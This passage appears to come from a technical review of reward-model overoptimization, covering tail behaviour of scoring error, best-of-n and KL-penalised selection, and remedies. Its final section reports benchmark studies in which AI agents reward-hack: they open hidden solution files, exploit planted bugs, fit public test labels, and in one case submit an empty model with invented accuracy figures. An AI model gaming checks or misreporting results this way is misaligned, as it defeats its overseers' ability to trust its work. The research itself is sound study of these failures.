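If the base model's scores are light-tailed, the right-hand side is finite for some c, so a limited KL divergence gives a limited average score. Kwa and colleagues also show that the largest possible gain in average score goes to zero as the divergence does. The same limit applies to quality if quality is light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model with a tiny KL divergence can then have an enormous average score but can't be noticeably better than the base model.

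The proof covers language models that write one token at a time, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text. It doesn't directly cover an agent using a computer that responds unpredictably.

Heavy tails also undermine the earlier result that the tilted model is best under a KL penalty, because they make the total Z infinite for every positive constant. There is then no tilted model, and the penalised objective has no maximum. A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so it does have a highest score, but the adversarial sentence that scored 100,000 affects tilting in much the same way as a heavy tail would.

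Such models exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the divergence could grow instead of shrinking. They consider failure likely when the developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. Within that limit, a model can improve its ordinary answers or make its exploits more extreme. Once exploits supply most of the average score, the model can raise its score a lot by giving up a little ordinary quality.

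They deliberately produced this failure in a one-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated an existing reward model's score as the measure of quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it used the word a very large number of times, and the total score passed one billion. Limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

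KL-penalised training works much better when quality and error are independent and light-tailed. The tilting weight then splits into two factors:

exp(c · (quality + error)) = exp(c · quality) · exp(c · error)

Because the two factors are separate, the distribution of quality changes exactly as it would if the developer had tilted by quality alone. The error moves the model further from the base model than necessary, but it does not reduce quality at a given c. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if quality has no maximum, its average grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. This conclusion requires tails that fall faster than exponentially, because with exponential tails Z becomes infinite at a finite value of c.

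### Tail-aware bounds

A different penalty can rule out the construction in the table. Rényi divergence generalises KL divergence with an order α, and for α above 1 it is

D_α(P‖B) = ln( Σ B(y) · [P(y)/B(y)]^α ) / (α − 1)

It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. A higher order penalises large increases in probability more heavily, even when they affect few outputs. With power-law scores, the changes in the table have an order-2 divergence of about 9.2 nats at a threshold of 100 and 18.4 nats at a million, whereas their KL divergence almost vanishes. If the base model's scores have a standard deviation of σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

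rise in average score ≤ σ · √(e^(D_2) − 1)

so a fixed order-2 budget limits the score whenever σ is finite.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived upper bounds on the rise in the average score that depend on how heavy the tail is. They assume that the probability of a score above x is about exp(−x^θ), up to a choice of scale, so a θ below 1 makes the tail heavy. The bound is of order D_α^(1/θ) when the divergence D_α is large, and of order (ln n)^(1/θ) for best-of-n. If θ is 1/2, for example, the best-of-n bound grows as the square of ln n. These theorems exclude power laws, for which the highest of n scores grows as a power of n.

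The bounds apply to the score, not to quality. Error with θ = 1/2 is subexponential, so if it is independent of quality and quality has a much lighter tail, the filtering theorem still applies and average quality still returns to the base level. Under best-of-n, the score then grows slowly, and eventually there is almost no gain in quality. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties kept a second reward model's ratings from collapsing where a KL penalty did not, but their theorems don't guarantee this result.

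### Early measurements of reward-model tails

Whether this matters in practice depends on how real scoring errors are distributed. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were too.

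Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama 2's texts, but its log probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 while diverging from Llama 2 by 13 nats. Filtering could raise the average score far more with the same divergence.

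These results suggest that the two reward models had light-tailed errors, but they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The results were puzzling even in 2024, because earlier experiments at OpenAI had shown that strong selection on a reward model's score could lower quality, which light-tailed errors independent of quality cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the errors did depend on quality.

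### When quality has a maximum

Many tasks have a best possible result, such as a correct answer, so quality can't grow without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a paper of October 2026 by a different group from the one behind *BoNBoN*, determined what an extreme score reveals in this case. They use the hazard slope of the error, which is the rate at which the logarithm of its density p falls:

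h(x) = −d/dx ln p(x)

An output with one more unit of quality needs one less unit of error to reach the same score. At high scores, the log probability of the smaller error is higher by about h nats. Suppose quality is bounded, the error is independent of quality, and h(x) approaches a limit λ as x grows. Then the distribution of quality among outputs with extreme scores approaches the base distribution weighted by exp(λ × quality). Filtering and best-of-n both converge to this distribution.

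Suppose that 10% of the base model's outputs are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an output with score s is good:

odds = (1/9) · p(s − 1) / p(s)

Good outputs start with a disadvantage of ln 9, or 2.2 nats, and the last factor shows how much of it their quality recovers.

With normal error and a standard deviation of 1, a score of s adds s − 1/2 nats to the log odds that an output is good. An output is more likely to be good than not once its score exceeds 2.7, and the share of good outputs approaches 100% as scores rise further. Laplace error has a constant hazard slope in its tails. With a scale of 1, every score above 1 adds exactly 1 nat, which makes the odds e/9 and keeps the share of good outputs at about 23% however extreme the score. With Student-t error, the hazard slope approaches zero. The score never adds more than 1.1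 nats with three degrees of freedom, and extreme scores add almost nothing, so the share of good outputs returns to 10%, where it was before filtering.

| Outputs the filter keeps | Good, with normal error | Good, with Laplace error | Good, with Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 33% | 23% | 24% |
| Top 1% | 56% | 23% | 17% |
| Top 0.1% | 74% | 23% | 13% |
| Top one in a million | 94% | 23% | 10.3% |
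| Limit | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The size of the error matters as well as its shape. Laplace error with a scale of 0.2 has a hazard slope of 5, which raises the limiting share of good outputs from 23% to 94%. With normal error the limit is always 100%, but the share approaches it slowly. Tightening the cutoff from the top 0.1% to the top one in a million requires a thousand times as many samples per survivor and still leaves 6% of the survivors bad.

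The curvature of the log density, which determined how two variables share a large sum, also determines whether harder selection can backfire. Gui and colleagues proved that if the log density of the scoring error never curves upward, average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the base distribution of quality. If it curves upward anywhere, there is some distribution of quality for which average quality is lower at a higher score than at a lower one.

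A heavy tail reduces quality only when selection is strong enough to pick outputs from it. For a case where half the outputs are good, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. The gain over the base average eventually shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, so a developer might never see the decline when ν is that high.

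Rare scoring failures are even harder to detect. Suppose the error is normal except on a random fraction f of outputs, where it has a power-law tail. Gui and colleagues show that average quality must eventually return to the base level, however small f is. But when quality lies between 0 and 1, these failures can change the average quality of best-of-n by at most n · f. If they affect one output in a million, the change for best-of-1,000 is at most 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 samples per prompt could therefore give excellent results without showing what happens with a billion samples.

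### When the error depends on quality

Even normally distributed error can make selection harmful if the error varies more among bad outputs. Suppose again that 10% of outputs are good. Good outputs have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while bad outputs have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero in both groups, and a random good output outscores a random bad one 67% of the time.

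| Threshold | Outputs the filter keeps | Good outputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 0.7% |

A good output needs an error of three standard deviations to score 4, but a bad output needs only two. Mild selection helps because good outputs score higher on average, but with a threshold above 2, the filter does worse than choosing at random.

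Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the error is normal, its spread varies continuously with quality, and only one level of quality has the largest spread, strong selection converges on that level. The dependence helps if that is the best level. But if the error is proportional to quality, and the worst outputs are further below zero than the best are above it, best-of-n converges on the worst outputs. The spread outweighs quality at high scores because it changes the log density in proportion to the square of the score, while quality changes it only in proportion to the score.

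The theorem about unlimited quality also fails when error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except for outputs with a quality between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an output with a quality of 6. As the score rises, average quality approaches 1, not the zero given in the paper, because normal error makes a high score most likely for the best of the mediocre outputs. With either limit, average quality stops growing even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

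A reviewer of Drake's post considered independence implausible for most applications. Developers usually choose a score because it tracks quality in familiar situations, but it may have no relation to quality in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one that contains extremely skilled manipulation. Such errors are systematic rather than random.

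Drake acknowledged that quality and scoring error are not independent in practice. More complicated plans may have larger effects and be harder to judge, which would make both quality and error vary more among them. This dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is especially easy to check.

Exploits break the assumption of independent error, since an exploit scores high because of its error and often has quality near zero. This is how selection on Wahi's scorer B could lower average quality, which would be impossible if error were independent.

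The odds formula for filtering needs no assumption of independence. Gui and colleagues give the corresponding formula for outputs that are either good or bad:

odds of good at score s = base odds · p_good(s) / p_bad(s)

Here p_good and p_bad are the densities of the scores in the two groups. At extreme scores, the group with the heavier tail dominates. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread dominates. A difference in average score determines which group dominates only if the spreads are equal too.

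As in the earlier example of rising thresholds, a few exploits can therefore make up most of the surviving outputs even when the scoring error is otherwise well-behaved. In the case with normal error and 10% good outputs, 94% of the survivors were good at the threshold that kept one output in a million. If one output in 10,000 is also a worthless exploit that passes every filter, that share falls to less than 1%.

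## What experiments with best-of-n and learned reward models found

Only experiments can show whether learned reward models make such errors, and how often a base model produces the outputs that trigger them. The usual experiment runs best-of-n with a reward model at increasing values of n and measures the selected output's quality by a more trustworthy standard. Depending on the reward model and the task, quality has kept rising, leveled off, fallen from the start, or risen and then fallen.

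### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used the proxies to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

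As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they found that the best-of-n results fit

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d)

and that the results of reinforcement learning fit

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how soon overoptimization cancels it. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For example, if quality peaked at n = 100, the whole gain would disappear at about n = 5 million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

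Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 draws. Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size while β fell steadily, which makes the peak later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also diverged further before quality fell. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early.

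Gao and colleagues recognized that normally distributed error independent of quality could not explain the fall, and attributed most of it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn to reward length because longer answers are better among ordinary answers, then keep rewarding it where it no longer helps.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design in 2026 with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study asks how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In its simplified theory, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and

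gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on the data has a simple explanation. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't include, so the most they can do is identify the best of the 2pM or so relevant answers that they do include. With 1,000 relevant comparisons the gain is at most 3.9σ, and with a million it is at most 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data thus raises the ceiling by only 38%.

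The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxy a curve in ln M fit almost as well as one in the square root of ln M. The law describes only the height of the peak, so it does not predict how much quality a developer loses by selecting past it.

Experiments with a gold model also count a bad answer as good when both the gold model and the proxy score it highly. The two may well share flaws, because the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem.

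### Possible shapes of the quality curve

Khalaf and colleagues argue that as selection becomes stronger, average quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for best-of-n and any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose that outputs are good if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9999th, and bad otherwise. The selected output is then good 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with 10 draws, 1% with 10,000 and almost always with 10 million, so average quality rises, falls and rises again.

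Gui and colleagues proved a version that does hold. The best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than the average quality of outputs does as their score percentile rises. If average quality has a single peak across the percentiles, the best-of-n curve has at most one, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where another draw doesn't help.

The number of draws at which quality peaks also gives a rough idea of how common the misscored outputs are. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, so going from n to n + 1 draws mainly tests outputs near the n/(n + 1) percentile of reward. If quality starts to fall after three draws, the misscored outputs begin around the 75th percentile, among outputs the base model produces often, whereas a fall that starts after 1,000 draws may come from outputs that rarely appear in an ordinary sample.

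### Failures concentrated in code

Gui and colleagues applied this analysis to a public collection of answers with known correctness. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had each contributed answers, 32 per prompt for about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

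For each pairing, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate in only six pairings, all on the programming task. Accuracy clearly rose before it fell in just one of the six, which used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With several of the other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as there were two answers to choose from. With 32 draws, accuracy was 16.5 points lower than with one for Starling-7B, 17.1 points lower for InternLM2-7B, and 7.6 points lower for Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

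Given a correct and an incorrect program, Starling-7B scored the correct one higher only 39% of the time, and Eurus-RM-7B did so 54% of the time, so these failures are hardly confined to the extreme tail. The errors must also be fairly common. Taking the best of n draws can make misscored outputs at most n times as common, so a loss of 16.5 points at n = 32 requires at least one output in 200 to be misscored, on average. Such errors are closer to those of Wahi's scorer B, which overrated the most common output, than to an error on one adversarial sentence in a million.

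An ordinary test of ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on n would help nearly as well as the new test of the top scores did (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But developers can't always rely on the ordinary test. In one of the paper's simulations, the scorer's errors varied more for bad outputs than for good ones. The scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

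Other simulations suggest that a better reward model delays overoptimization but doesn't prevent it. With a heavy-tailed error, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss in quality after the peak from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

The lack of failures on the other four tasks is only partly reassuring. The experiment used 32 answers per prompt, so its results don't show what would happen with best-of-1,000, and the reward models are old by the standards of late 2026.

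### A failure on mathematics that depended on the format

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the curves fell by a statistically clear amount.

The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input. With Tulu-3 8B as the reward model, results on the competition problems were best at about four draws and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at n = 256. Without the question, a reward model may score answers by their style, and selecting from more draws may make this worse.

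A control experiment undermines that explanation. To remove the question, the researchers had submitted the answer as if it were the user's message. When they instead kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak moved to n = 96 and the later loss shrank to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The reward model still ranked 70% of pairs correctly, down from 74% with the question. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused much of the original failure. Apparently, a small change in how a developer presents outputs to a reward model can change which ones it scores highest.

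### A clear rise and fall on school mathematics

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a large fall in accuracy even when the reward model was given the question. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With their main reward model, an older one from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer but small reward models.

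By the same bound as before, misscored answers as rare as one in 6,600 could have caused the 7.7-point loss at n = 512. The bound gives only a minimum, so they could also have been much more common.

The researchers tested whether the misscored winners were unusual answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base model. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from its score. The table gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

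| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed about four fifths of the fall. Yu and colleagues describe the resulting curve as rising steadily with n, but in their results it ends 1.5 points below its peak. The other two sets are harder, and the second network had not trained on them. On those sets, the combined method still lost 2.3 and 7.5 points.

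The penalty alone, which selects the most familiar-looking of 512 answers, gave higher accuracy on all three sets than the reward model did at its best n. This supports the idea that the bad winners were atypical. It also shows that this reward model added little useful information, particularly on the harder problems.

Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. Many of the responses selected at n = 512 therefore probably gave no answer that the grading program could read. The penalty favored answers in the usual format, so some of its benefit may have come from formatting instead of better reasoning.

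### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Each proposed fix for overoptimization relies on an assumption about which outputs the reward model scores wrongly, so whether the fix works is evidence about what causes overoptimization.

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether each pairing needed a limit and what it should be, then tested the choice on the other half. On the six pairings with bad top scores, this gained an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. But for a reward model such as Starling-7B, the best limit was a single draw, which means not using the reward model at all. A limit can prevent the loss in quality from selecting among too many outputs, but it can't improve on the reward model's results at its best n. Setting the limit also requires outputs of known quality.

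Khalaf and colleagues' hedged selection is more flexible. It draws n outputs and applies tilting within that set. With a large constant this is best-of-n, and with a constant of zero it is the base model. The best constant between these extremes is one at which quality and score are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, because a slightly stronger preference for high scores would then neither help nor hurt. (Khalaf and colleagues first convert scores to percentiles.)

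They tested this on a simulated flaw in which the proxy agreed with quality except in the top 5% of outputs, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, hedging gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on labels from a gold model, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. When quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, hedging reached the peak and stayed there. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best constant for hedging was zero. Like a limit on n, hedging needs some outputs of known quality, and it works whatever makes the top scores misleading, so we can learn little from its success about the routes involved.

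In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes it as penalizing the chi-squared divergence from the base model instead of the KL divergence. An output's weight then grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. Chi-squared divergence is the order-2 Rényi divergence on another scale, so the earlier bound on the score also applies to the scoring error. The average error can rise by at most √(chi-squared divergence) times the error's standard deviation under the base model. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 499, so the average error could rise by as much as 22 standard deviations. With weights proportional to the score, the divergence is 1/3 and the limit is 0.58 standard deviations. But the average score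 then rises only from 0.50 to 0.67, whereas best-of-1,000 raises it to 0.999.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Yu and colleagues report that Huang's method avoided the fall at large n, but for most combinations of models it struggled to beat best-of-n at a well-chosen n. The guarantee requires only that the scoring error be small on average under the base model. Every large departure from the base model counts as equally dangerous under this guarantee, even one toward outputs that really are better.

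Best-of-Tails tries to decide how cautious to be for each prompt. It looks at how closely the highest scores bunch together below the maximum possible score. If many outputs are close to the maximum, it uses weights nearly proportional to the score, and if few are, it uses nearly exponential ones. (The paper calls the first case heavy-tailed, although a score with a maximum can't have a heavy tail in the usual sense.)

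Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and science questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws grew, best-of-n's performance often rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's leveled off early. Best-of-Tails beat both in some combinations and roughly matched the better one in others. It also avoided the decline on open-ended requests, where another reward model judged quality.

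The main advantage of Best-of-Tails is that it needs no outputs of known quality to set its level of caution. This is also its weakness, because the same distribution of scores can arise from excellent outputs or from misscored ones. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting which pairings needed a limit on n. They used a different measure of the scores, so this isn't a direct test of Best-of-Tails, but it suggests that the shape of the score distribution alone doesn't reliably show where the scores are wrong.

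The penalty on unfamiliar answers is the best evidence about the cause, because it works only if the misscored winners differ from typical outputs. Yu and colleagues also tried having the second network predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. At the setting that worked best at n = 512, this variant's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method. It apparently matters that an answer is unusual in ways the reward model's activations represent. The penalty would probably not help with the programming failures found by Gui and colleagues, because the misscored programs were common and so would not be penalized as unfamiliar.

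### Do the winners share a route?

Average quality can't show whether selection concentrates on one route. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the 30% of winners that are wrong might all be long answers with a confident tone, or they might contain hundreds of unrelated mistakes. Both outcomes are compatible with the claim that filtering selects the most likely route, because that route may be only slightly more likely than the others. Researchers have to read or classify the winners to tell these cases apart.

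Gui and colleagues did some of this for the six programming failures. The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function, include a description of what it did, and come with an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to contain repeated examples or tests. This pattern fits a route in which the base model writes a tidy, well-explained program with a mistake in its logic. But the researchers describe these features as correlations and did not edit programs to see which features raised the score.

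Length alone can't explain the results. The public collection also includes a deliberately naive scorer based on verbosity, and its top answers were less accurate than average on all five tasks. If the learned reward models had mainly rewarded length, they should have failed on the same tasks, but most did well on every one.

Yu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K of a bad answer that received a high reward. The problem says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. One answer, written in numbered steps, used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50. It also didn't follow the required format for the final answer. The reward model scored it among the highest of 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and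 moved a short, correct answer to another problem from 976th place to first. The researchers conclude that the reward model rewarded detail as if it were quality, though two chosen examples can't show how many of the high-scoring answers had this flaw.

Comparing base models under the same reward model gives the strongest evidence that the base model matters. When Eurus-RM-7B scored answers to the programming task, the four highest-scoring programs from Llama 3 8B were 13.0 points more accurate than its average program, while the top four from Claude 3 Haiku were 12.7 points less accurate than its average. The other five reward models with failures also helped some language models and harmed others. Each reward model scored every language model's outputs the same way, so the difference must come from what the language models wrote and how often they wrote it.

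Gao and colleagues found no such difference when they replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. The two models belonged to the same family and had trained on the same demonstrations, so they may have produced misleading answers at similar rates. Models from different developers vary more in how they answer, which could explain why the choice of model mattered much more in the programming experiment.

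Existing data could be used to test the claim directly. Khalaf and colleagues used a public dataset with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Researchers could sort a small random sample of these answers by style and type of error, estimate how often each type reaches a high score, and forecast which types should win at n = 1,000. They could then check the forecast against the remaining answers. Sorting would be the hard part, because a learned reward model has no obvious list of exploits and an answer can be long, flattering and mistaken at once.

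## Whether agents take exploits that are easier than honest work

An agent's exploits are easier to observe than a reward model's mistakes, because editing a test file or opening a hidden answer leaves a trace in the logs. Researchers can also make either the honest work or the exploit harder without changing the rest of the task. By the odds formula, exploits should make up a larger share of the passing outputs when honest work passes less often, and a smaller share when exploits pass less often.

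Most experiments report the share of all runs in which the agent takes an exploit, rather than the share of passing runs. They also involve no selection by score, so they measure the model's existing behavior. If an agent took an exploit in 5% of runs on every task, that share would stay at 5% as honest work got harder, but exploits would make up more of the passing runs because fewer honest attempts would pass.

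The two quantities are closely related when an agent keeps trying until its own tests pass. Suppose that each attempt passes honestly with probability h and through an exploit with probability e, and that the agent stops at the first pass or after k attempts. The probability that the run ends in an exploit is

e / (e + h) · [1 − (1 − e − h)^k]

An agent that retries until an attempt passes filters its own attempts. Suppose each attempt has probability e of passing through an exploit and h of passing honestly, and the agent gets up to k attempts. The probability that the run ends in an exploit is the exploit's share of passing attempts, e/(e + h), times the probability that at least one attempt passes, 1 − (1 − e − h)^k. With e = 1% and k = 10, this is 2.0% if h is 50% and 7.7% if h is 5%. Harder work can therefore make exploits more common in whole runs even if the agent is no more inclined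 to cheat on any single attempt. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong.

### Making honest work harder

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching large logs or training a small predictive model. Each step had a standard and a hard version with the same exploits available. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. A successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The share of runs with an exploit was higher on the hard versions for all 13 models, and the average rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard versions but used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the hard ones, though neither increase is statistically clear alone.

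Retrying can't explain all of this. When Thaman linked the steps into chains, exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and much more common in chains of five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, so it can't filter its own attempts there. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't verify their work. One agent, for instance, found that a checking program never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

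*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in text games. The researchers gave five models access to files that included the game's solution and its source code, which had a deliberate bug. Software recorded whether the model opened the solution or used the bug. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling it more. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game, though each combination had only 10 runs per level. File operations didn't count as turns, so cutting guesses in Wordle made honest play harder without making the solution file harder to read.

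Evidence from ordinary programming tasks is less direct. Zhao and colleagues found that visible and hidden test results differed by at most 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, but by up to 100 points for those with over 25,000. Most of the gaps arose because parts of a program failed to work together, so the finding mainly shows that visible tests overrate long programs more than short ones, and is little evidence of how often agents cheat.

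*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that exploit rates on programming problems generally fell as models solved more of the problems. The odds formula would suggest this for passing outputs, but better models might still take exploits on harder tasks that the benchmark lacks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found that more models tended to attempt exploits on tasks with more variable rewards. The study treats this variation as a sign of difficulty. But a pass/fail reward varies most when a model passes half the time, and not at all when it always fails, so the pattern may not extend to the hardest tasks.

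### Making exploits harder

Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the exploit in an experiment with Wordle, where the only exploit was to open the solution file. They ran each of the five models 30 times at each difficulty level.

| Level | Where the solution was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the starting folder, with its location given in the prompt |
| 1 | In the starting folder, among irrelevant files |
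| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with irrelevant files at every level |
| 4 | Among many more folders and files |
| 5 | As in level 4, but encrypted, with the key in another folder |

Average hack rates fell as the level rose. The drop was most abrupt for Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, which opened the file in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level. At level 1, a single command would have shown them the file. The drop probably happened because the prompt no longer drew their attention to it. The exploit was therefore an unlikely route for these two models, even though it took little effort.

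A hack rate also differs from the probability that an exploit succeeds. Opening the solution file counted as a hack whether or not the model won. In other tests by the same group, reading the solution reliably raised the win rate, but using a bug helped in some games and made little difference in others. A filter that kept only wins would favor the exploits that work.

Thaman made exploits harder by protecting the files used for grading, restricting access to other files, randomizing intermediate results and verifying each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The result shows that closing exploits works, but because these measures blocked some exploits completely, it is weaker evidence than the Wordle experiment of how models respond when exploits take more effort.

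### Planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied tasks in which an exploit could score higher than any honest solution. Seven agents each received training data and a public test set, and tried to improve their predictions on the test set. A separate held-out set, which the agents never saw, showed whether the improvement was real. Each of the three families of tasks had its own planted shortcut:

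- **Entity overlap:** The same sources, such as users or devices, appeared in the training data and the public test set. An agent could look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it.
- **Near duplicates:** Rows in the public test set had near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
- **No signal:** The labels were coin flips, so no honest method could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy, but an agent could fit its predictions to the public labels.

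Two AI judges examined each final submission and found reward hacking in 57.1% of their judgments. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in over half its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Judgments finding reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 82.5% |
| Near duplicates | 72.5% |
| No signal | 16.3% |
| 100 rows of data | 70.7% |
| 10,000 rows | 52.7% |
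| 100,000 rows | 47.9% |

The high rates may partly reflect selection within each run. Agents had instructions to keep a change if it improved the public score and to undo it otherwise, though nothing enforced this. In the first two families, honest predictions can't match the shortcut's score, so an agent that follows the instructions will keep the shortcut once it has tried it. If one experiment in ten used the shortcut, 65% of runs with ten experiments would end with it. Prasad and colleagues measured only the final submissions, so their results don't separate how often agents try the shortcut from the effect of selection.

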